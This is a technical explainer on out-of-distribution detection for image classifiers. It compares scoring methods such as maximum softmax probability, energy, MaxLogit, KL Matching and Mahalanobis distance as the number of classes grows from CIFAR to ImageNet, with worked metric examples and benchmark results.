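# Out-of-distribution detection with many classes: from CIFAR to ImageNet

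## The detection task, the datasets and the measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs to a machine-learning model that differ in kind from its training data. For image classifiers, these are usually pictures of things that belong to none of the trained classes. A classifier assigns every picture to one of its classes, even when none fits. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier that, without a detector, would label a user's selfie as a dish. A detector flags such pictures so that a person or another system can deal with them. Images of the trained classes are called in-distribution (ID), and images of anything else are OOD. The distinction depends on what the picture shows, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class.

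Researchers developed most of the early detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of thumbnail-sized images with 10 and 100 classes. Classifiers in practical use often have many more classes, and researchers now usually use ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000, to represent that setting. Many detectors that did well on the CIFAR datasets were less accurate or ranked lower on ImageNet-1K.

In open-set recognition, a model must classify images of known classes correctly and reject the rest, which is essentially the same task as OOD detection. Yang and colleagues find that the two differ mostly in their testing conventions. Open-set tests usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD tests use one dataset as ID and others as OOD.

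### From an image to a decision

Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, whose classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and feed it a photograph of an apple. The last layer of the network outputs ten numbers, one per class. These raw outputs are the logits. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the frog logit is 3, the bird logit is 2 and the other eight are 0. The softmax function turns logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

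$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

For the apple, the exponentials are about 20.1 for frog, 7.4 for bird and 1 for each of the other eight classes, which add up to 35.5. Dividing by this total gives frog a probability of 0.57, bird 0.21 and every other class about 0.03. The ten probabilities sum to 1 for any picture, and there is no eleventh class for "none of these", so all of the apple's probability is divided among animals and vehicles.

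A detector needs a single number per image, its score. The simplest choice is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \, p_i(x)$$

The apple scores 0.57. A photograph of an actual frog, with a frog logit of 7 and the same values elsewhere, scores 0.99. The last step is a comparison with a threshold $\gamma$, which Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, write as

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{in}, & S(x) \ge \gamma \\ \text{out}, & S(x) < \gamma \end{cases}$$

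With $\gamma = 0.8$, the detector accepts the frog and rejects the apple. Accepted images keep the classifier's usual prediction. Practitioners usually choose $\gamma$ using only ID images, so that the detector accepts a high share of them, typically 95%.

### Why MSP became the baseline

MSP is an unreliable measure of confidence. The exponential grows fast, so a modest change in a logit can change the probability a lot. A four-point change in the frog logit moved the score from 0.57 to 0.99. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a small network for handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They still argue for using MSP to detect OOD images because these tend to get lower maximum probabilities than correctly classified ID images, and a threshold needs only that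 ordering, not accurate probabilities.

The score also requires no extra computation, because any softmax classifier already produces it. The same paper supplied standard tasks in vision, language and speech, along with measures for comparing later methods. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". According to the survey, earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public datasets. The survey still rated MSP a general-purpose baseline that was hard to beat.

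Post-hoc detectors such as MSP work on a trained classifier without changing its weights, and *BootOOD* (2025) describes them as scoring rules on top of a fixed classifier. They are useful because, as Yang and colleagues point out, retraining a production model can cost too much. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) presents an early example, ODIN. ODIN divides every logit by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax, and changes the pixels slightly to raise the top probability. The pixel change can affect ID images more than OOD ones, which widens the gap between their scores. Other detectors change the training, through a different loss or extra images that stand for "unknown". Comparing them with post-hoc methods takes more care because the underlying classifier is no longer the same.

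### The CIFAR test and ImageNet-1K

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, of which 10,000 are for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, which UCF's dataset page, *CIFAR-10 & CIFAR-100*, lists under 20 superclasses. Researchers usually train a classifier on one of the two, then treat its test images as ID and images from unrelated datasets as OOD. The detector scores both sets. Common choices for the OOD images are SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), Textures (close-ups of surfaces and patterns) and Places365 (scenes), all reduced to CIFAR's image size.

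The two CIFAR sets also serve as OOD data for each other. Both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so their pictures look alike and differ mainly in what they show. A picture of a house number, by contrast, differs from a CIFAR photograph in both content and appearance, and a detector may use either difference to tell them apart.

The choice of OOD sets has changed. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested CIFAR against scene photographs and synthetic noise. The shared benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used six sets for CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, the handwritten digits of MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same six. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also averages over six sets, but three of them are versions of the scene collections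 LSUN and iSUN. One of these is a resized LSUN that Zhang and colleagues had left out because visible artefacts in the images make detection trivial. The "CIFAR-10 average" can therefore cover rather different datasets from one paper to another.

ImageNet-1K has more classes than CIFAR and larger images. It is the 1,000-class dataset from an annual recognition contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) document in detail in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Its images are ordinary photographs at full resolution. Huang and Li resize them to 480×480 pixels for their tests, which is 225 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR image.

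| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Training images per class | Image size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 32×32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 32×32 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | varies |
| ImageNet-21K | 21,841 | 14,197,122 (whole set, no official split) | from fewer than ten to thousands | varies |

The table doesn't show how similar the classes are. CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs, while ImageNet-1K has 120 breeds. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 other categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. A classifier for this set has to separate animals that many people would confuse, and its detector has to reject inputs that resemble these classes but belong to none of them. MSP in particular gets worse as the number of classes grows.

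Having more classes also makes the test set harder to assemble. To confirm that a photograph is OOD, someone must check that it shows none of the dataset's classes, of which CIFAR-10 has ten and ImageNet-1K has a thousand, some of them obscure.

### WordNet and ImageNet-21K

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, called synsets, which each stand for one concept. The word "crane" belongs to two noun synsets, the bird and the machine, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that ImageNet-1K has a separate class for each. WordNet also links every concept to broader and narrower ones. Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, trace one chain of links from animal to vertebrate, bird, aquatic bird and swan.

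The full ImageNet collection, with 21,841 synsets, is called ImageNet-21K, and ImageNet-1K is a subset of it. The contest organisers picked the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another, which means that a list with "whippet" cannot also include "dog". ImageNet-21K has no such rule and contains both "chair" and "furniture". Each picture has only one label, which may come from any level of the hierarchy. Ridnik and colleagues show two photographs of cows, one labelled "cow" and the other "animal".

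An ImageNet-21K image whose label is not an ImageNet-1K class is not necessarily OOD for an ImageNet-1K classifier. An image labelled "animal", for example, could show a whippet, which is an ImageNet-1K class. This matters because ImageNet-21K has some 20,000 classes outside ImageNet-1K, which makes it an obvious place to look for OOD test images. Anyone who uses it this way first has to check the label hierarchy for classes above and below those in ImageNet-1K. Even then, an image may contain other objects that its single label does not cover.

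### FPR95 and AUROC

Two numbers dominate the literature. FPR95 fixes the threshold at the point where the detector accepts 95% of ID images, and gives the share of OOD images that it accepts at that same threshold. FPR stands for false positive rate, with ID as the positive class. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses no fixed threshold. The curve plots the share of accepted ID images against the share of accepted OOD images as the threshold slides from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image:

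$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{ID}} > S_{\text{OOD}})$$

with ties counting half. A perfect detector reaches 100% and a random one 50%.

Both are easy to work out by hand. Here are invented MSP scores for ten ID and five OOD images, with the frog and the apple from above among them:

- ID: 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.79, 0.72, 0.64, 0.41
- OOD: 0.90, 0.68, 0.57, 0.45, 0.30

Ten images cannot split at 95%, so the example uses 90%, which makes the measure FPR90. Accepting nine of the ten ID images puts the threshold at 0.64. Two OOD images, at 0.90 and 0.68, reach it. FPR90 is therefore 2/5, or 40%. (With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 the 95% threshold is simply the 9,500th highest score.)

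For AUROC, count for each OOD image how many ID images score higher:

| OOD score | ID images above it |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 |
| 0.68 | 8 |
| 0.57 | 9 |
| 0.45 | 9 |
| 0.30 | 10 |

The total is 40 out of 50 possible pairs, so AUROC is 80%.

The two measures respond to different changes in the scores. If the highest OOD score rises from 0.90 to 0.98, only one ID image remains above it, and AUROC drops to 37/50, or 74%. FPR90 stays at 40%, because the OOD image was already over the threshold. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. Accepting the tenth ID image too lowers the threshold to 0.41, which lets in four of the five OOD images and doubles the false positive rate to 80%.

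Papers differ on which class is positive, which can confuse readers who compare them. Liang and colleagues treat ID as positive, as the example does. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive and let higher scores mean "more likely OOD". AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel showed, because reversing both the labels and the sign of the score preserves every pairwise comparison. FPR95 depends on the convention. With OOD as positive, it is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. In the example, the detector must catch all five OOD images to reach 95%, so it has to reject every image scoring 0.90 or below, including six of the ten ID images.

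AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common OOD images are. This is convenient for comparing detectors, but less so for running one, because the proportion of OOD images affects how many rejections are correct. Suppose 100 images in a stream of 10,000 are OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It rejects 60 of the OOD images and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 ID images, so only about one rejection in nine is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one class greatly outnumbers the other, so they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes the proportions into account.

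## Why softmax confidence weakens as classes multiply

In 2021 Huang and Li measured how much MSP deteriorates as the number of ImageNet-1K classes grows. They fitted a ResNetv2-101, a 101-layer convolutional network, to 700 training images from each of 50 randomly chosen classes, then repeated this with 200 classes, 300, and so on up to 1,000. The OOD images always came from the same four sources: plant species from iNaturalist, nature scenes from SUN and Places, and surface patterns from Textures. MSP's average FPR95, the share of OOD images it wrongly accepted, rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

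### What else changed besides the number of classes

Huang and Li also ran a version with 35,000 training images in total, which leaves 700 per class at 50 classes but only 35 per class at 1,000. MSP deteriorated faster in this version. Its FPR95 rose by 56.74 points on iNaturalist, compared with 42.34 points when every class kept its 700 images, and went from 14.45% to 88.02% on Places. A shortage of training images therefore makes the problem worse but does not explain most of it. Extra images beyond 700 per class don't help much either. With the full ImageNet-1K training set, MSP's average FPR95 was 76.96%, practically the same as with 700 per class.

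Other differences are harder to rule out. Accuracy almost certainly fell as classes were added, because choosing among 1,000 classes is harder than choosing among 50, but Huang and Li don't report accuracy for the individual subsets. The classes also became more alike, since a random draw of 50 contains about six of ImageNet-1K's 120 dog breeds and the full set contains all of them. More of the OOD images also resembled a known class. ImageNet-1K has classes for lakesides and valleys, which look like some of the SUN scenes, but a draw of 50 leaves out any given class 95% of the time.

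Training may have differed as well. If the subset runs followed the paper's standard schedule of 20,000 steps with 512 images each, the 50-class network went through its training images about 290 times and the 1,000-class network about 15 times. Huang and Li started all their experiments from a backbone (the part of the network that turns an image into features) that Google had already trained on ImageNet-1K, so the 50-class detector could draw on features learned partly from the 950 classes left out of its subset. A network trained from scratch on 50 classes might well do worse, which would make the curve less steep.

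An earlier comparison suggests that accuracy matters a good deal. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, trained one ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet-1K classes and another on 217 classes of Places-434, a collection of scene photographs. They tested each network on random noise, on photographs from the other collection, and on the classes of its own collection that they had held out of training. MSP got these AUROCs:

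| OOD images | 500 ImageNet classes | 217 Places classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 97.6% | 75.8% |
| The other collection | 82.3% | 60.4% |
| Held-out classes | 78.5% | 58.9% |

MSP did far worse on Places, with 217 classes, than on ImageNet, with 500. The Places classifier was also much less accurate, at 55.06% against 78.04% for ImageNet. Roady and colleagues conclude that detectors which threshold the network's output depend strongly on its accuracy. Their results show that MSP can do worse with fewer classes when those classes are harder to classify. But the results are not direct evidence about the slope that Huang and Li found, because Roady and colleagues did not vary the number of classes within a dataset.

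The 2020 journal version, *Are open set classification methods effective on large-scale datasets?*, kept the 500 ImageNet classes and varied the network, from 10 to 152 layers and from 16 to 128 filter channels per layer. AUROC on the held-out classes rose along with classification accuracy. Some of the deterioration in Huang and Li's experiment could therefore come from falling accuracy. The two causes are hard to separate because adding similar classes also makes a classifier less accurate.

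### More terms in the denominator

Softmax divides by a sum that has one term for every class. Suppose an image produces one logit of 6 and leaves all the others at 0. With 10 and with 1,000 classes, MSP is

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+9} \approx 0.98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+999} \approx 0.29$$

The top logit is the same in both cases, but 999 small terms outweigh it where nine did not.

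This is only an illustration, since training also changes the logits. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.02 with 10 classes and 1.25 with 1,000, so training pushes the correct logit up more strongly with 1,000 classes. With 1,000 classes, a logit of 10.7 would bring MSP back to 0.98.

Lower scores do not by themselves make a detector worse, because AUROC depends only on the order of the images and FPR95 uses a new threshold for each classifier. If every image had one raised logit and zeros elsewhere, MSP would rank images by that logit regardless of the number of classes. The extra terms in the softmax denominator would matter only if someone applied a 10-class classifier's threshold, such as 0.8, to a 1,000-class classifier. AUROC falls or FPR95 rises only if the extra classes change the order of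 the images by lowering ID scores more than OOD scores.

Roady and colleagues also tried one-vs-rest training, which has no shared denominator. Each class has its own yes-or-no output, and the outputs need not add up to 1. The highest output reached an AUROC of 63.9% on held-out Places classes, better than the 58.9% of MSP after ordinary training, but only 69.8% on held-out ImageNet classes, where MSP reached 78.5%. Changing the loss also changes the features, so these results don't isolate the effect of the denominator, but removing it did not solve the problem on ImageNet.

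### Similar classes share probability

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) gives a reason why adding classes might lower the maximum softmax probability (MSP) more for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones. A network that cannot decide between similar classes, such as ImageNet-1K's many dog breeds, spreads its probability over them. MSP is then low for a familiar object because its exact class is hard to determine.

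Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes sees a dog of a known breed. Five similar breeds each get a logit of 12, and the other 995 classes get 0. An image of something unknown produces a single logit of 8 and 999 zeros. Their MSP scores are

$$\frac{e^{12}}{5e^{12}+995} \approx 0.20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+999} \approx 0.75$$

The classifier assigns the five dog breeds a combined probability of 99.9%. But MSP uses only the largest single-class probability, which ranks the dog well below the unknown image, so any threshold that accepts the dog also accepts the unknown image.

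FPR95 is sensitive to such cases because it allows the detector to reject only 5% of ID images. Dog breeds alone make up 12% of ImageNet-1K's classes. If half of the dog photographs in the test set were as ambiguous as this one, the threshold would have to drop to about 0.20.

These logits are invented as well. More training might separate the five breeds, and a real OOD image could divide its probability among several classes. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the sharing of probability with example images but do not measure how much of MSP's weakness it causes. They report a related result on MS-COCO, using photographs of everyday scenes that contain several labelled objects. For a network trained to detect all the objects in a photograph, the largest logit gave an AUROC of 90.3%. Putting the same logits through softmax, which makes the objects share a total probability of 1, lowered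 AUROC by 19.6 points.

### MaxLogit and energy

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the largest logit itself as the score, and call this MaxLogit:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_i f_i(x)$$

The energy score combines all the logits. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give its formula with a minus sign in front. Without the minus sign, a higher score means that the image is more likely ID:

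$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)}$$

Both scores put the two invented images in the right order:

| Score | Known dog, five logits at 12 | Unknown image, one logit at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| MaxLogit | 12 | 8 |
| Energy | 13.61 | 8.29 |
| MSP after dividing the logits by 10 | 0.0033 | 0.0022 |

Taking the logarithm of MSP shows how the three scores are related:

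$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

For the dog, MaxLogit minus the energy score is 12 − 13.61 = −1.61, and for the unknown image it is 8 − 8.29 = −0.29. The dog has the higher MaxLogit and the higher energy score, but MSP depends only on the difference between them, so it is higher for the unknown image. The four breeds that compete with the top one raise the dog's energy score, which is reasonable if the question is whether the image is familiar, but they lower its MSP.

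The last row of the table shows why ODIN's temperature scaling helps: here a temperature of 10 is enough to reverse the order. At very high temperatures $T$, MSP is approximately

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max}(x) - \bar f(x)}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the image's logits. Images are then in the order of their largest logit minus their average logit, so ODIN's temperature turns MSP into something close to MaxLogit. In the experiments of Roady and colleagues, ODIN raised AUROC on held-out ImageNet classes from 78.5% to 85.2%. According to the journal version, a well-chosen temperature alone accounts for much of this gain, with almost no extra computation. On the held-out Places classes, however, ODIN scored 47.4%, slightly below chance.

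MaxLogit's advantage over MSP is small on CIFAR-10 and larger on Places365 and ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues report that average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.08% with MSP to 90.22% with MaxLogit. It rose from 76.0% to 85.8% with a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, and from 85.2% to 87.2% with one trained on ImageNet-1K.

These averages mix photographs with synthetic images. About half of the Places365 gain comes from computer-generated blobs, on which AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. Without the blobs, the average gain is about 6 points. On Places69, which contains scene classes outside Places365 and is the test set most similar to the training data, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 got slightly worse, from 88% to 89%. The reported ImageNet average for MSP, 85.2%, appears to be wrong. The six individual results average 83.8%, which would make the gain about 3.5 points instead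 of 2. On the three ImageNet tests that use photographs, the average rose from 78% to about 82%.

The gain was also larger on Places365 than on ImageNet-1K, even though Places365 has fewer classes. This fits the results of Roady and colleagues, whose scene classifier did worse than their object classifier despite having fewer classes. How easily the classes are confused seems to matter at least as much as how many there are.

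Djurisic and colleagues report results for MSP and energy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same architecture (DenseNet-101) and the same six OOD sets, which allows a closer comparison between 10 and 100 classes. Energy's lead over MSP in AUROC grew from 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 (94.57% against 92.46%) to 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 (81.19% against 74.36%), but its lead in FPR95 shrank from about 22 points to 12. Whether energy's advantage grows with the number of classes therefore depends on the metric.

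On ImageNet-1K, the type of OOD image made more difference. Djurisic and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 separately on far-OOD images, which are easy to tell from the known classes, and near-OOD images, which are hard to tell from them. Energy raised far-OOD AUROC from MSP's 85.23% to 89.47%. On near-OOD images, its AUROC was 75.89%, no better than MSP's 76.02%, and its FPR95 was about 3 points worse.

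The dog example suggests why, because a photograph of a breed outside the 120 could raise the same five logits to 12. It would then have the same MSP, MaxLogit and energy as the known dog, and no other function of the logits could separate the two. Logit scores can correct for probability being split among similar classes, but they can detect an unknown image only if its logits differ from those of known images. Detectors that use the network's internal features have more information.

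### KL Matching

Instead of discarding the softmax probabilities, Hendrycks and colleagues' second detector, KL Matching, compares them with what is normal for each class. Some classes usually get a confident prediction, and others usually share probability with their neighbours. For each class $k$, the method takes the held-out ID images that the classifier assigns to $k$ and averages their probability distributions into a template $d_k$. It uses the predicted classes, so these images need no labels. A new image's score depends on its distance from the nearest template:

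$$S_{\text{KL}}(x) = -\min_k \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i(x) \log \frac{p_i(x)}{d_{k,i}}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the model normally divides probability among the same five breeds for images of the dog's breed, the dog matches its template and scores 0, the highest possible score. Suppose the unknown image's nearest template has 0.99 on the top class and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly. The image has 0.75 on that class and spreads the other 0.25 evenly, so its divergence is about 0.60 and its score is −0.60. The unknown image scores lower than the dog despite its higher confidence because that confidence is unusually low for the class it resembles, while the dog's is normal for its breed.

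A separate threshold for each class is a simpler way to allow for such differences. Roady and colleagues tried this and got an AUROC of 78.6% on held-out ImageNet classes, against 78.5% with a single threshold. Any advantage KL Matching has probably comes from using the whole distribution.

In the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues it performed much like MaxLogit, with an average AUROC of 88.7% on ImageNet-1K and 85.8% on Places365. Blobs again affected the comparison: on ImageNet-1K, KL Matching reached 99% on them and MaxLogit 79%, while MaxLogit did slightly better on the photographs. Huang and Li's 2021 comparison used only photographs and the ResNetv2-101 with all 1,000 classes:

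| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.29% | 76.96% |
| Energy | 82.74% | 71.03% |
| KL Matching | 83.82% | 54.30% |

KL Matching's lower FPR95 came from two of the four test sets. KL Matching scored 27.36% on the iNaturalist plants and 49.70% on Textures, while energy scored 64.91% and 80.87%. On the SUN and Places scenes, the two methods were within about two points. KL Matching was slower because it compares every image with every template, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of classes. Huang and Li's test took 20.6 minutes with KL Matching and 3.1 minutes with either MSP or energy.

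### Does the number of classes affect the logits?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for MaxLogit by saying that logits, unlike probabilities, are "not affected by the number of classes". They do not test this claim separately. It is true in a narrow sense, because adding an output to a finished network leaves the existing logits unchanged. But MaxLogit is the maximum over all the logits, so it can only stay the same or rise when an output is added.

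Adding classes is likely to raise the largest logit more for OOD images than for ID images. For an ID image, the correct class often has the largest logit already, so adding classes doesn't change the maximum. An OOD image has no correct class, so each new class is another chance of an accidental match. If its logits were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest would average about 1.5 with 10 classes, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Real logits are not independent, but their maximum also tends to rise as classes are added.

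Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, provide a good test. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which can classify an image by comparing it with a list of class names. The similarity to each name serves as that class's logit, so adding names leaves the other logits exactly the same. They ran it with 100 ImageNet classes and with all 1,000, and used the same three OOD datasets both times. The average AUROCs were:

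| Score | 100 classes | 1,000 classes | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.35% | 77.15% | −13.20 |
| MaxLogit | 90.10% | 76.96% | −13.14 |
| Energy | 89.14% | 74.80% | −14.34 |
| LogitGap | 91.44% | 79.23% | −12.21 |

MaxLogit's performance fell as much as the softmax score's. The larger test also added ID images from the other 900 classes, so the number of classes is not the only possible cause of the drop. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that using logits makes a detector unaffected by the number of classes.

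LogitGap is the detector that Liang, Hou and colleagues propose. They observed that ID images tend to have a higher top logit and lower runners-up than OOD images, so they subtract the average of the runners-up from the top logit. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z'_1, z'_2, \dots$, the score is

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x) = z'_1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} z'_j$$

If $N$ covers all the classes, this ranks images in the same order as MSP at very high temperature. Liang, Hou and colleagues found that the lowest logits differ little between ID and OOD images and mostly add noise, so by default they keep only the top 20%, or 200 logits for ImageNet-1K. The invented dog then scores 11.76 and the unknown image 8. With $N = 5$, the dog would score 0, because the only runners-up would be the four breeds that tie with the top one. So $N$ must be well above the number of classes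 that a typical image resembles. A second version of the method chooses $N$ using at most 100 ID images and artificial OOD examples made from their features. It raised the 1,000-class average only slightly, to 79.41%.

The paper also proves that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than the softmax score's if the softmax temperature exceeds $2(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, that threshold is nearly 2,000, whereas ordinary MSP uses a temperature of 1. At such high temperatures, the softmax score ranks images almost exactly as LogitGap does with all the classes included, so the proof offers little support for preferring LogitGap to ordinary MSP. The evidence for LogitGap comes from the experiments, where it beat MaxLogit by 2.3 points on ImageNet-1K.

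Liang, Hou and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, where only ten classes share the probability. MSP and MaxLogit had nearly the same average AUROC, 89.83% and 89.90%, but MSP had the lower FPR95, 37.17% against 48.23%. But in the CIFAR-10 results that Djurisic and colleagues list, energy had a much lower FPR95 than MSP, 26.55% against 48.73%. The networks differed, and only three of the six OOD sets were the same. Even with the same ten classes, either softmax or logit scores can have the lower FPR95.

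## Why detectors change rank between CIFAR and ImageNet

A classifier's last layer computes the logits from a longer list of numbers, called features or activations. A ResNet-18 produces 512 of them per image and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048. Many post-hoc detectors measure some property of these features or alter them before the last layer uses them. Each of these detectors relies on some pattern in the features of ID images, and a pattern that holds in one trained network may be missing from another.

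In 2023 Zhang and colleagues ran the same detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other three. These are the far-OOD AUROCs of MSP and seven detectors that the rest of this section explains, with each detector's rank among the eight:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
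|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.73% (4th) | 77.76% (7th) | 90.13% (6th) | 85.23% (7th) |
| ODIN | 87.96% (7th) | 79.28% (6th) | 91.71% (4th) | 89.47% (5th) |
| Mahalanobis | 89.72% (6th) | 69.39% (8th) | 74.72% (8th) | 74.25% (8th) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 92.20% (3rd) | 82.92% (1st) | 88.06% (7th) | 86.38% (6th) |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.96% (2nd) | 82.40% (2nd) | 93.16% (2nd) | 90.18% (4th) |
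| ViM | 93.48% (1st) | 81.70% (3rd) | 91.26% (5th) | 92.68% (3rd) |
| ReAct | 90.42% (5th) | 80.39% (5th) | 92.31% (3rd) | 93.67% (2nd) |
| ASH | 78.49% (8th) | 80.58% (4th) | 93.90% (1st) | 95.74% (1st) |

ASH is last on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet-1K. Some of the smaller differences between detectors mean little. For example, MSP and ReAct are 0.3 points apart on CIFAR-10, where ReAct's standard deviation over three training runs is 1.4 points. ASH's 12-point deficit is much too large to be explained by variation between training runs.

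The detectors rank differently again on near-OOD data. Nearest neighbour leads on CIFAR-10 with 90.64%, but on ImageNet-1K it gets 71.10%, 5 points below MSP. On ImageNet-200, MSP ranks first of the eight detectors with 83.34%.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$. The detector averages the features of each class's $N_c$ training images into a class mean, then estimates one covariance matrix for all classes together from all $N$ images:

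$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\,\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

The score is the distance to the closest class mean, with a minus sign so that higher means more likely ID:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, \big(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

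The inverse covariance matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where ID features vary a lot. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 1. An image 2 units from the class mean has a distance of 2²/4 = 1 if it deviates along the first feature and 2²/1 = 4 if it deviates along the second.

The formula models every class as a Gaussian and gives them all the same covariance matrix. Sharing a matrix is hard to avoid on ImageNet-1K because some classes have only 732 training images, and a covariance matrix estimated from 732 images in 1,024 dimensions has no inverse. But the shared matrix then has to describe the spread of a thousand classes, from dog breeds to lakesides.

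In Huang and Li's 2021 test with 1,000 ImageNet classes, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 62.02%, compared with 79.29% for MSP. Three years earlier, it had been among the strongest detectors on CIFAR. Part of this contrast comes from how researchers tested the detector. Zhang and colleagues point out that early papers, including Lee's, chose their settings using test images. When Zhang and colleagues chose settings on separate images, the detector did slightly worse than MSP even on CIFAR-10.

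The number of classes doesn't explain the remaining changes in rank in any simple way. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, far-OOD AUROC fell by 20 points for Mahalanobis and 13 for MSP. From ImageNet-200 to ImageNet-1K, which has five times as many classes, it fell by only half a point for Mahalanobis.

Relative Mahalanobis fits an additional Gaussian to all the training images, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to each class. Features that are unusual for every class then count for less, so the score depends more on differences relevant to class. This change raised far-OOD AUROC by about 12 points on ImageNet-1K and by 13.5 on CIFAR-100.

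### Feature norms and Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why the Mahalanobis detector works well on some ImageNet classifiers and badly on others that are just as accurate. They compared two transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. They used OOD images from NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked individually for ImageNet-1K objects. The detector had an FPR95 of 31.3% with a vision transformer (ViT) of 84.5% accuracy, and 58.2% with a SwinV2 of 87.1% accuracy.

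The two networks differ in how much their feature norms, the lengths of their feature vectors, vary across images. Gaussian feature vectors in many dimensions should all have nearly the same length, because the squared length adds up many terms whose fluctuations mostly cancel. With 1,024 independent Gaussian features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length would be about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2 and found similarly uniform lengths, but the lengths of SwinV2's real features varied far more, both between classes and within them. In the ViT, the lengths varied about as much as the Gaussian model predicts.

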